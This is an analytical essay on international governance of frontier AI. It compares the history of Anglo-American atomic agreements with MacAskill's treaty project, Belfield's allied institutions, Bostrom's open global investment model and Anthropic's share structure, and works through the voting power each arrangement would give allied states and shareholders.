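Britain exercised its right of consent once. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Howe attended, but the committee merely "took note" that the American and British governments had agreed. Wilson attached no condition, though he said that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with President Truman in Berlin. The Americans kept to the agreement, but Britain wanted the same thing they did, so the episode does not show that a British refusal would have stopped them.

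The rule against giving information to third parties worked against Britain. In 1944 the Americans discovered that Britain had promised to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French patents. The United States and Canada objected, and Britain broke its promise to France.

After the war, the promise to exchange information mattered most to Britain, but the Quebec Agreement was a poor basis for it. Arneson pointed out in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, written for the State Department, that the agreement's only purpose was to produce the weapon quickly for the common safety during the war. Any British claim after that rested on a memorandum that Churchill and Roosevelt had signed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944. It provided for "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes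 after the defeat of Japan, until both sides agreed to end it.

Hardly anyone in Washington knew about the Hyde Park memorandum. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. In the covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill explained that a trusted officer was bringing a photograph of the memorandum by air. Groves questioned whether the document was genuine until the American copy turned up many years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. It had been filed there apparently because someone thought "Tube Alloys" had to do with ships.

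In November 1945 Truman, King and the new British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, signed a short statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". There had been no time to draft a proper replacement for the Quebec Agreement, according to minutes published by the U.S. State Department. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and asked for American help. Truman replied in April 1946 that the statement covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included designs for a plant. Attlee complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium, which benefited them, but much less on work that would benefit Britain.

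The wartime agreement's secrecy now made it harder to replace. Under the United Nations Charter, members had to register new treaties, and the Americans feared that publishing an atomic pact would disrupt the UN talks on international control.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. The Act created a category of "restricted data" that officials could not share with any foreign country, including allies. Congress did not know about the Hyde Park memorandum when it voted. A spy scandal had also made sharing politically difficult, after a Soviet defector's revelations led to the conviction of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Montreal. When the Act took effect, British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier.

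Historians disagree about how much the Act changed. Lee discusses recent work that calls its importance a myth, on the grounds that the United States had sought a monopoly since it first took the bomb seriously. Truman refused to help with the British reactors more than three months before he signed the Act, which gives that view some support. But the Act prevented later presidents from restoring the exchange without Congress, whereas Truman could have reversed his earlier refusal on his own authority.

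### Uranium and the end of the consent clause

During the war Britain did not need uranium ore, and the United States took all the ore from the Congo. From July 1946 the two countries split new supplies equally. Britain's programme was still small, so Britain accumulated ore it could not yet use while the Americans ran short. By November 1947 Britain held 3,250 tons.

That shortage brought the Americans back to negotiate. Four of the five American aims that Arneson lists for the new talks concerned uranium. The other was to "tidy up" the wartime agreements. This had become urgent because a congressional committee had learned of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947 and was furious that Britain had a veto over American weapons.

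The Americans had leverage too, because Britain needed money from the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid for Europe. Forrestal, in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense*, describes a meeting that November at which Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett told two senators that his aims included scrapping the consent clause and moving most of Britain's uranium to Canada. One of them, Arthur Vandenberg, said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if Lovett failed. According to Forrestal, the senators also believed that the United States needed Canada's consent to use the bomb, which the agreement had never required.

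Lovett was gentler with the British. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) record that he proposed starting afresh and explained that most of the Americans present were new to the subject and had struggled to work out what the countries had agreed.

On 7 January 1948 the three governments adopted a new arrangement, the modus vivendi, as an agreed minute of the committee. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto but also escaped the President's control over its commercial use of atomic energy. From then on, the United States received most of the available uranium. In return, it agreed to exchange information with Britain in nine areas, as far as each country's law allowed. Arneson acknowledged that, because of the McMahon Act, the Americans were more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked.

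Uranium therefore got Britain a negotiation and a modest amount of information, but it did not restore the wartime partnership. It also gave leverage only while the Americans were short of it. Canada had much less leverage during the war, when the Americans had plenty of ore from elsewhere.

### Why the promises failed

Britain's rights depended on Roosevelt and Churchill, but by the end of July 1945 Roosevelt had died and Churchill had lost an election. Their successors had to work from texts that few officials had seen. Congress had not approved the promises and was free to ignore them when it legislated.

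Publishing the agreement might not have saved it. Congress would probably have rejected the consent clause in 1943, so without secrecy Britain might never have obtained a veto. American interests also changed after the war. The United States had a working bomb and much less need of British scientists, and some officials worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. This roughly fits Stone's theory of informal governance, in which the stronger state overrides an arrangement when the stakes are high. But a ratified treaty would at least have forced the Americans to repudiate it openly.

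The two main promises failed in different ways. The United States could end the exchange of information by no longer sending any, and Britain could do little except complain. The Americans evidently thought they needed Britain's agreement to remove the consent clause, even though the clause was secret and Congress had never approved it. In 1948 Britain could therefore trade its veto as well as the uranium, though it is hard to tell how much the veto added to its bargaining power.

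### How cooperation resumed in 1958

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, partly out of resentment at the McMahon Act. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, had argued for a British bomb a few months earlier after an unpleasant telephone call with his American counterpart, because he did not want any successor to be talked to that way.

The wartime partnership made the British programme easier. Only about 30 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb, but nearly a third of the long-term members led research groups, according to Lee. They took their expertise home and could still use it after Congress closed the American files, although they lacked some important knowledge, notably of plutonium metallurgy.

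Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but the test did not restore the partnership as Britain had hoped. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb the next month, and Britain was again years behind. In November 1957 Britain successfully tested its own hydrogen bomb design. Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1958, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that resumed their nuclear cooperation.

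Besides the British tests, the Soviet launch of the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957 probably contributed to the new agreement, because it gave the Americans another reason to work with their allies. But Britain now had useful knowledge of its own to exchange, as it had in 1941. The new agreement also had a firmer legal basis than the Quebec Agreement, because Congress had changed the law to permit it.

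The comparison with frontier AI has a clear limit, because the American state developed the bomb, with the Army running the project. ICI lent Britain managers and Eldorado sold ore, but no company owned the weapon or could offer it to foreign customers. The history of the Quebec Agreement is good evidence of how informal rights between governments fare when the stronger government loses interest, but much weaker evidence of how a company would treat a foreign partner such as AISI, which lost its access to American models in 2026.

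## "Intelsat for AGI": a treaty project with weighted votes

In January 2026 William MacAskill, who had co-written the study of Intelsat ten months earlier, suggested that a group of states should jointly own and direct the project that builds AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes this proposal, which he named "Intelsat for AGI", and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The treaty would set out the allies' rights, whereas Britain's rights over the atomic bomb rested on a secret agreement that Congress had never approved.

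MacAskill presents the idea as tentative. He does not plan to continue this line of research, and he expects many of the details to be wrong. He included them anyway because some event could suddenly make governments want an international project, and they would then need a design quickly.

By AGI he means an AI system, or several systems together, that can do essentially every economically useful task people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The cost condition makes this definition stricter than the one in the Intelsat study. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached AGI. The treaty is interim, and its members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

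### Members, developers and the board

The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other states, including China, could join later by buying equity in the project, as could large companies.

The project would hire one or more developers; MacAskill mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would own the resulting models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the developers would otherwise run. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project pause for a few months when development becomes dangerous.

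The project can only keep such a lead if nobody else trains comparable models. In MacAskill's summary, members ban all frontier training outside the project. But the draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) if the project approved and inspectors checked that the model was not learning to automate AI research to any meaningful extent.

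Each country that supplied more than 1 percent of the investment would have a representative on the board. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and if the members invested that much, a seat would cost over $10 billion. Companies would have no seats or votes, however much equity they owned. Comsat, by contrast, managed Intelsat and cast the largest block of votes. A contractor would still have influence, because it would employ the people who understood the model.

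### Who could decide what

Votes follow equity, which MacAskill divides like this:

| Holder | Share of equity | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15 percent | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10 percent | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23 percent | Countries only |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For these decisions, its Banzhaf index would be 1 and every other member's would be 0. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

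The draft treaty's list of major decisions covers the choice of developer, limits on the values and loyalties the developer may give the AI, the deployment of a model and the release of its weights. It also includes the transfer of intellectual property rights to companies, the exclusion of a willing member, whether a country is in good standing, enforcement and amendments to the treaty. A separate clause requires a supermajority for the project's responsible scaling policy, which sets out the precautions it must take as its models become more capable. All other decisions are ordinary. Withdrawing a model from foreign users is not on the list, so the United States could apparently do that alone. It could apparently also license an American company to train a large model outside the project and refuse a license to a Dutch company.

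The United States could block any major decision, including enforcement action against itself, because the other members could not reach two thirds without it. Any four founders could also block a major decision, because the remaining five would be too few to pass it. The four chip-supplying founders could therefore do so together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If the Five Eyes voted together, they would still need one chip supplier's support to pass a major decision.

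Countries that joined later would have much less power. If every percentage point of equity carried one vote, the nine founders would together have 67 votes, just above the required two thirds. The other members would have 33, a third of a vote too few to block a decision, so their votes would matter only when the founders disagreed.

### Shares that carry no vote

This arithmetic changes if some of the equity carries no vote. The United States would have 52 points out of however many counted:

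American share of the votes = 52 ÷ (100 − points without a vote)

If companies bought 22 of the 23 points for sale, the United States would reach two thirds of the votes by itself, because the companies' points would carry no vote.

Countries in good standing would together receive 10 points of equity without having to join or invest, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for member countries only. If those points carried no vote, companies would need to buy only 12 points to bring the United States to two thirds of the vote.

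The United States might even start with two thirds, because the project would sell the 23 points in stages. The table shows the main possibilities.

| Equity without a vote | Points that count | American share | Points the United States needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52.0 percent | 14.7 |
| The 10 reserved points | 90 | 57.8 percent | 8.0 |
| 22 points held by companies | 78 | 66.7 percent | None |
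| The 10 reserved points and 12 held by companies | 78 | 66.7 percent | None |
| The 23 points for sale, before anyone has bought them | 77 | 67.5 percent | None |
| The 10 reserved points and the 23 unsold ones | 67 | 77.6 percent | None |

The draft treaty contains no rule for choosing between these counts. MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, which is correct only if all 100 points count in the total. But the draft bases major decisions on "vote share", which would more naturally exclude non-voting equity.

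In the last four rows, only the second condition, that six founders must agree, would restrain the United States. A major decision would then need the United States and at least five of the other eight founders. The United States is indispensable in all 93 groups that meet this requirement. Each other founder is indispensable in the 35 groups where exactly four of the remaining seven also agree. The Banzhaf index is therefore 93 ÷ (93 + 8 × 35), or about 25 percent, for the United States and about 9 percent for each other founder. New Zealand would have as much power here as Germany, even if it owned less than 1 percent.

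But the draft treaty leaves this condition out. It requires only two thirds of the vote share, so an American government with two thirds could pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight, since MacAskill offers the draft as a fuller version of the same proposal. It would be easy to correct, but without the condition the allies may have no formal power over the most important decisions.

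### What would happen if the United States took over

MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the project's data centres once it had AGI, so he proposes three physical and technical safeguards in addition to weighted votes.

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If the American government took over the project, it could not easily seize data centres in countries such as Canada or Japan. But it would still control half of the chips, which would be enough to run the model and continue training it more slowly. The draft treaty is also worded loosely enough that the second half could be in the United States, a founding member, because it places that half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries".

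The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If a switch works by sending the chips a stop signal, the host country can block it by cutting the cable. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes a better mechanism in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A separate processor on each chip needs a regularly renewed digital certificate from another party, and without one the chip slows down or stops. Cutting the cable would then disable the chips.

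Even that design would have to withstand engineers with unlimited physical access and the resources of a superpower. Belfield expects such features to take years to build into new generations of chips. The features would also create a weakness, because an enemy who obtained one founder's switch might be able to stop the whole project.

MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, he mentions a milder alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. After a takeover, the allies could keep their chips from the Americans, but the American chips would still work.

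80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a proposal for similar switches between rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, suggests a deal between the United States and China under which, if the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began. Both countries would give up something comparable, whereas in MacAskill's project the United States would expose far more computing power to its allies' switches than any ally would expose to American ones.

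The last safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and split the key among the nine founders, so that at least six must cooperate to unlock them. MacAskill suggests a standard method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. A simple version uses a straight line to split a secret number among three people so that any two can recover it. Suppose the line starts at the secret number, 7, and rises by 3 at each step. Each person receives one of its heights after one, two and three steps: 10, 13 and 16. Any two people can work out the slope and trace the line back to 7, but one person alone cannot, because a line from any starting number could pass through that person's height. For six of nine, the method uses a curve that takes at least six points to determine. Real systems also use a special kind of arithmetic so that too few shares reveal nothing about the secret.

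Divided keys protect a stored model well, but a model normally has to be unlocked to be used. While it is running in an American data centre, the host could try to copy the weights. Secure areas on the chips might prevent this, and MacAskill proposes dividing the keys only if it is technically feasible. The keys also cannot stop the United States from ordering the contractor's staff to train a new model on American chips, though this might take months.

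The United States might also dislike that this division would let six of the other eight founders unlock the model weights without it, even though it could veto any major decision.

None of these safeguards would reliably stop a determined American government. They would make a takeover slower, more expensive and impossible to hide, which could deter it. The allies' remaining leverage would be the supply of new chips. Belfield thinks this leverage would be strong, because advanced chips go out of date within a few years or even months. But Forethought considers that the first AGI project might quickly gain an overwhelming advantage. In that case, a chip embargo would probably come too late.

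### States outside the founding group

Most countries would be unrepresented parties in the project. A country would be in good standing if it had verifiably not trained a model above the threshold without permission and had not attacked a member. Countries in good standing would get some of the profits, limited access to the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

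MacAskill divides half of the reserved 10 percent of equity equally among countries and the other half by population. With roughly 195 countries in good standing, each would get about 0.026 percentage points from the equal half, worth some $256 million a year if the project made an annual profit of $1 trillion. India, with somewhat less than a fifth of the world's population, would receive about 0.9 percentage points in total. That share would give India valuable income but not a seat on the board.

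Outsiders would find the promises hard to enforce. Whether a country is in good standing is a major decision made without its own government, and the draft treaty provides no court or appeal. If the United States used AI against an outside country, it could veto enforcement of the sovereignty promise.

Forethought calls the choice of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. MacAskill defends it as perhaps the only feasible arrangement, because the United States would not accept less influence. He also rejects one vote per country on principle. In Forethought's companion note on world government, he writes that it would give each of around 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. He rejects votes in proportion to current population too, because a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens.

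The same note argues that little would be lost by leaving most countries out, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a change of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This is a fair argument that a coalition is much better than a dictator, but a weaker one for excluding the rest of the world, because that last order of magnitude contains most of the people alive. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. However, opinion polls are poor evidence of how governments would vote on an AI project.

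An earlier proposal, the Frontier AI Collaborative, started from the needs of these outside countries. Ho and colleagues described it in 2023 as a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to societies that the market serves badly. They compared it to Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. The Collaborative could adapt models to neglected languages, set fair prices and pay for training and infrastructure.

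Ho and colleagues saw a serious difficulty with this, because a general-purpose model can be dangerous wherever it is useful, and the Collaborative might spread it to people who would misuse it. They also doubted that access alone would help countries without the schools, power supply and local businesses to use it. MacAskill's answer is to let outsiders use some models remotely but not hold the weights. Only members would have a right to buy the most advanced chips, so outsiders would find it hard to build an alternative.

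Taiwan is the most surprising absence among the founders. It has the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and MacAskill counts TSMC's cooperation among the project's benefits. He leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", as it does in the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a discount in return for its factories. But even if China stayed out, Taiwan would have no share of the keys, no switch and no vote among the founders.

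Chinese membership would also conflict with American policy, since China would gain the right to buy chips that American export controls now deny it. Read literally, the draft treaty would make China hard to exclude, because turning away a willing investor requires a major decision by the members. Under the six-founder condition, four allies could let China in over American objections.

### Whether the allies could bargain first

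MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, so that they can act as a real check on it. Together they could refuse to supply it with chips or chipmaking machines, or threaten to sell them to China. They could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. Given enough time, they could build their own project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing.

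The European governments that negotiated over Intelsat show that countries can form a bloc and get better terms. But they were neighbours with an existing conference, and the United States brought in Canada, Japan and Australia to balance them. All three would be founders of the AI project, and Washington could again offer each a separate deal. A country that signed early might get a data centre or more equity, while one that held out might get nothing.

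Belfield considers a rival project that would combine Dutch and East Asian chips, British and Canadian talent, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Its greatest weakness is probably defence, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could replace it. He therefore calls the project very much a second-best option that might still give the allies some leverage.

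MacAskill thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for so little. Such modest demands make an agreement easier to reach but limit what the allies would gain. If they used their leverage only to get the terms in the draft treaty, they could end up with no power over ordinary decisions and an uncertain veto over major ones.

### Belfield's four institutions

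In MacAskill's plan, one organisation builds AGI, decides who else may train large models and judges which countries have broken the rules. The states that own it would profit from refusing a competitor. Belfield divides these tasks among four institutions:

- **Domestic regulation:** each country requires developers to report large training runs, protect their models and pass tests before release. Regulators might later have to approve a run in advance.
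- **An International AI Agency:** this would set common standards, check that countries follow them and help to spread the benefits. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement:** countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large quantities only to countries that meet the agency's standards.
- **An allied public-private partnership:** the United States, its allies and leading companies would build data centres and train frontier models together.

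The agency could have far more members than the partnership. By Belfield's count, 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the IAEA. Countries outside the partnership could then have a say in the standards the partnership must meet, and the agency could inspect the partnership's facilities. But Belfield admits that an agency of American allies without China is more likely. The agency's separation from the partnership would also be incomplete, because its main sanction would depend on the chip-making countries, several of which would be partners in the project under inspection.

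The allies would have weaker formal rights in the partnership than in MacAskill's project. Belfield considered unanimity, one vote per state, and IMF-style weighted votes, but thought they all risked deadlock or the US being outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting the others, who could object or leave. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the level of technology each receives depends on how much it pays.

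The more a member's departure would hurt the others, the stronger its threat to leave. The Netherlands could withdraw its chip-making equipment, but a country that had contributed only money would lose its access and might not get the money back. The founders in MacAskill's proposal would at least have equity and, if the treaty included the six-founder condition, an equal say in whether to deploy a model.

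Belfield suggests that, if security were good enough, the partnership could send the model weights to a licensed organisation in each participating country. This could be worth more to an ally than a vote, because an ally with a working copy could keep using the model after a dispute with Washington. A copy would also protect the ally better than one ninth of an encryption key, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

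He would also begin more cautiously. The members would order the next generation of chips, train one model as a pilot, and invest more only if it went well. Chip-makers would give the partnership priority access to their newest chips, and perhaps exclusive access for a time. Developers that stayed out would not be banned from frontier training, but they would have to manage with smaller models or older hardware, so the effect could be close to a ban.

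### The main objections

A single project to build the world's most powerful AI risks concentrating power. MacAskill replies that coalition members will insist on checks because they fear one another, and that few democratic leaders want to become dictators. This argument is fairly convincing when the alternative is a purely American government project, but less so when the alternative is several competing companies under regulation. MacAskill himself lists concentration of power among his main doubts about replacing those companies with a single project. Belfield replies that rising costs have already reduced the field to about four American projects, but he accepts that going from four to one would concentrate power further. Kokotajlo would instead let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities.

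Since writing the proposal, MacAskill has become more hesitant about it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up AI research by a fairly modest amount, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems do what people want. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly that can slow development.

He also worries about bureaucracy, because a slow project could fall behind its rivals or handle a dangerous model badly. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) answers that the allies would influence only a few decisions, while the United States ran the project from day to day. But deploying a model is one of those decisions, and developers release new models often. Intelsat's interim rules lowered the required majority if the committee had not decided within 60 days, but MacAskill's draft has no such fallback. The F-35 is not reassuring either, since Belfield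 notes that it became notorious for delays and excessive costs.

Including more countries also gives spies more opportunities. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, worked on the Manhattan Project as a British citizen. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and he would put the project's data centres in the United States under American security. He adds that in 2024 the companies could not reliably keep out criminal gangs.

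Belfield's answer conflicts with MacAskill's safeguards, which include spreading data centres across the founding countries to make an American takeover harder. Spreading them out creates more places to steal from and may slow training. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took about twice as long to train when the work was split across separate sites. A member would prefer Belfield's design to MacAskill's if it feared theft more than it feared the United States.

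The United States may refuse to join. MacAskill offers it a majority of the votes, help with the costs and a secure supply of chips. If nobody paid for the 10 reserved points, the American share of a $1 trillion investment would be about $580 billion. That is less than the US government would pay for a purely national project, but private investors now fund most frontier AI, so it would be a new public expense.

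MacAskill thinks an American government would be more willing to agree to such a project if it expected AI to improve explosively fast, since it would then take the technology and its allies' threats more seriously. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as important in the way electricity was. In that case they would have little reason to ban their own companies from frontier training. Belfield's proposal would give allies no votes, yet Belfield still ranks an allied project as less feasible than either a private or a national one.

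## Open global investment: influence through shares in the developer

MacAskill's treaty project would restrict frontier training outside the project, so existing developers and the American government have good reason to resist it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) instead proposes leaving the companies in place and letting people and governments everywhere buy their shares.

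One or more companies would develop AGI under the law of their home state. That state could still forbid a dangerous model, set security standards and vet staff to keep out spies. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax away its profits or force foreign shareholders to sell. Other governments would regulate what the company sold within their own borders.

Bostrom thought in June 2025 that the world was already fairly close to this model. Anyone could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta, and large investors from countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. He mainly wants wider ownership and stronger protection for the owners. He takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there were to be only one, its home state could restrict rival companies' access to chips and let it buy those companies.

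### Why Bostrom prefers shares

Company law and property rights already exist, and Bostrom thinks they may be more reliable than an institution that governments invent for AGI. His model could also start immediately, whereas a treaty might take years. Private investors could pay for much of it, and today's developers would object to it less than to a government takeover.

Bostrom also hopes that part-ownership would make rival states less hostile, because a country that expected to share an American company's profits would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He accepts that this would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today. It might slow them a little, and it could matter more if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

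Shareholders might restrain the home state too. If influential people in the United States and abroad owned part of the company, they would have a reason to oppose a government seizure, because they would lose money. Bostrom compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with uncertain rule of law. Intelsat's members were governments and telephone operators, so it lacked this group of influential private owners. Some governments might still prefer an Intelsat for AGI, because it would seem more legitimate and the United States would not tax their profits first.

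The legal argument has some merit. Britain could not enforce the Quebec Agreement in court, while the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, including property that foreigners own. But compensation protects only the value of an investment, so a state that had bought shares to influence AI would lose that influence even though it got its money back.

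### How share classes divide ownership from votes

Bostrom suggests that the company could issue three classes of share, all with a claim on profits but with different voting power: for example, 1 vote for each class A share, 10 for class B and 1,000 for class C. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and the company could give class C shares to founders and other key parties.

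Suppose the company issues 1,000 shares:

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of the company | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 900 | 90 percent | 7.6 percent |
| B | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 percent | 7.6 percent |
| C | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 percent | 84.7 percent |

A single class C share has more votes than all 900 class A shares combined. A state with 100 class A shares owns 10 percent of the company but has 0.85 percent of the 11,800 votes. Bostrom mentions 20 percent as a possible limit for any one country, and a state with that much in class A shares would have 1.7 percent of the votes.

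The state has even less influence than its 0.85 percent of the votes suggests. A proposal needs 5,901 votes to pass, so it passes if six class C shares are voted for it and fails if only four are, regardless of how the other shareholders vote. The state's 100 votes can matter only when the class C shares are split five to five and the remaining shareholders are also almost evenly divided.

Joining the framework for responsible AI would give a state more voting power. With all 90 class B shares and 10 class A shares, it would still own 10 percent of the company, but it would have 7.7 percent of the votes. However, Bostrom notes that the United States could use the right to buy class C shares as leverage, for example to persuade countries to join its export controls on chips. The home state would then choose which foreigners got a meaningful vote, and on what political terms.

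### What a shareholder can and cannot obtain

Shareholders receive part of any profit the company pays out, and those with voting shares can vote in elections for directors. Directors can replace a chief executive, so a large block of votes could eventually change a developer's policy. But shareholders usually vote once a year, and developers release models far more often.

If AI advances very fast, Bostrom expects many decisions to depend on the judgement of a few people in key positions. He suggests the company could meet regularly with a government task force, or government representatives could work inside it. These officials would come from the home state, so foreign shareholders would probably lose influence when the most important decisions had to be made.

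Owning shares does not necessarily give a state much information about the developer. A listed company has to publish its accounts and main risks, but a state can read those without owning any shares. The state would need a separate agreement to see confidential test results.

A foreign state that tried to buy real influence would also face the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. CFIUS can block a controlling stake, and sometimes a large minority one, or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. A foreign state could therefore lose its shareholder rights because its stake was large enough to give it influence.

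Ordinary shares do not give their holders a right to use the company's models or decide where it sells them. The company makes those decisions, and its home state can overrule it. Bostrom thinks the United States might restrict sales of models with military uses, even to its own citizens. Shareholders would have a claim to compensation for a seizure, but usually not for an export ban or a delayed release, which would count as ordinary regulation.

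Bostrom proposes several protections against a takeover, including laws and treaties. Like MacAskill, he suggests data centres in several countries and switches that foreign governments share. If nine countries held keys and the American data centres needed regular signed messages from four of them to keep running, six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the centres down. This would give foreign governments real power, but the United States would have to agree to it first. Open global investment would then need the kind of difficult negotiation between governments that Bostrom hoped to avoid.

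Other governments would also have some influence that does not depend on shares. They could keep the company out of their markets, put diplomatic pressure on the home state or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory.

### Who cannot buy

People without savings or access to a stock market could not take part directly. Bostrom accepts that individuals in poorer countries would have very little influence, and suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. Investors from countries under American sanctions might need special waivers, although the purest version of his model would allow them to invest.

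He argues that a purely American government project would exclude even more people. His evidence is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is:

Gini coefficient = 1 − *p*

Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a national project that they shared equally would have a global Gini coefficient of 0.96. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership has a coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

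This comparison works reasonably well for profits but badly for votes. In the example above, 1 percent of the shares carry 85 percent of the votes, so influence would be much more concentrated than ownership. Many small investors also own shares through funds, whose managers cast the votes. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Savers do not elect fund managers, though Bostrom compares these three to elected representatives.

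### Anthropic's share classes and its state investors

In November 2026 Anthropic became the first specialist developer of frontier AI to sell shares to the public. It raised $107.3 billion at $83 a share, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. OpenAI did not plan to list before 2027.

The listing moved Anthropic closer to Bostrom's model, because anyone with access to the American stock market could now buy a share. But at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion, a 1 percent stake cost about $15 billion, more than the annual output of many small countries.

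Anthropic's five share classes also separate ownership from control. The table is based on the description of the company's filing in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, except for the class A total, which comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share, 49.9 percent of general votes in total |
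| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | A single share with 50.1 percent of general votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five trustees who have no financial stake | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Strategic partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few issues |

The founders' share carries a majority of the votes on general questions. Its Banzhaf index is 1 and every other shareholder's is 0, the same result as for the United States on ordinary decisions in MacAskill's project. A fund with 5 percent of the class A shares would have about 2.5 percent of the general votes and could never change a result. Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so if a simple majority of them decides, any four founders can control the outcome.

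Founder control could end if fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days in a row. That begins a 450-day transition, after which Anthropic cancels the class F share without payment. Public shareholders could then decide general questions. But the rule does not cancel the trust's share, so the trust could still choose most of the directors.

State funds have invested heavily in Anthropic. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, owned about 1 percent after investing more than $4.5 billion, according to an unnamed source cited in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026) counted MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, among the listing's main beneficiaries in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*.

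According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus names only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders. It omits investors that hold less than 5 percent and are not selling, so it does not give the size of GIC's or MGX's stake. GIC and Anthropic declined to comment on GIC's holding, so any special right to information that GIC negotiated is not public either. Spark Capital, the only venture firm known to have had a seat on Anthropic's board, first invested $75 million in 2023, when the company was much smaller. An early investor may have been able to get a seat for far less money than a sovereign fund later paid for its shares.

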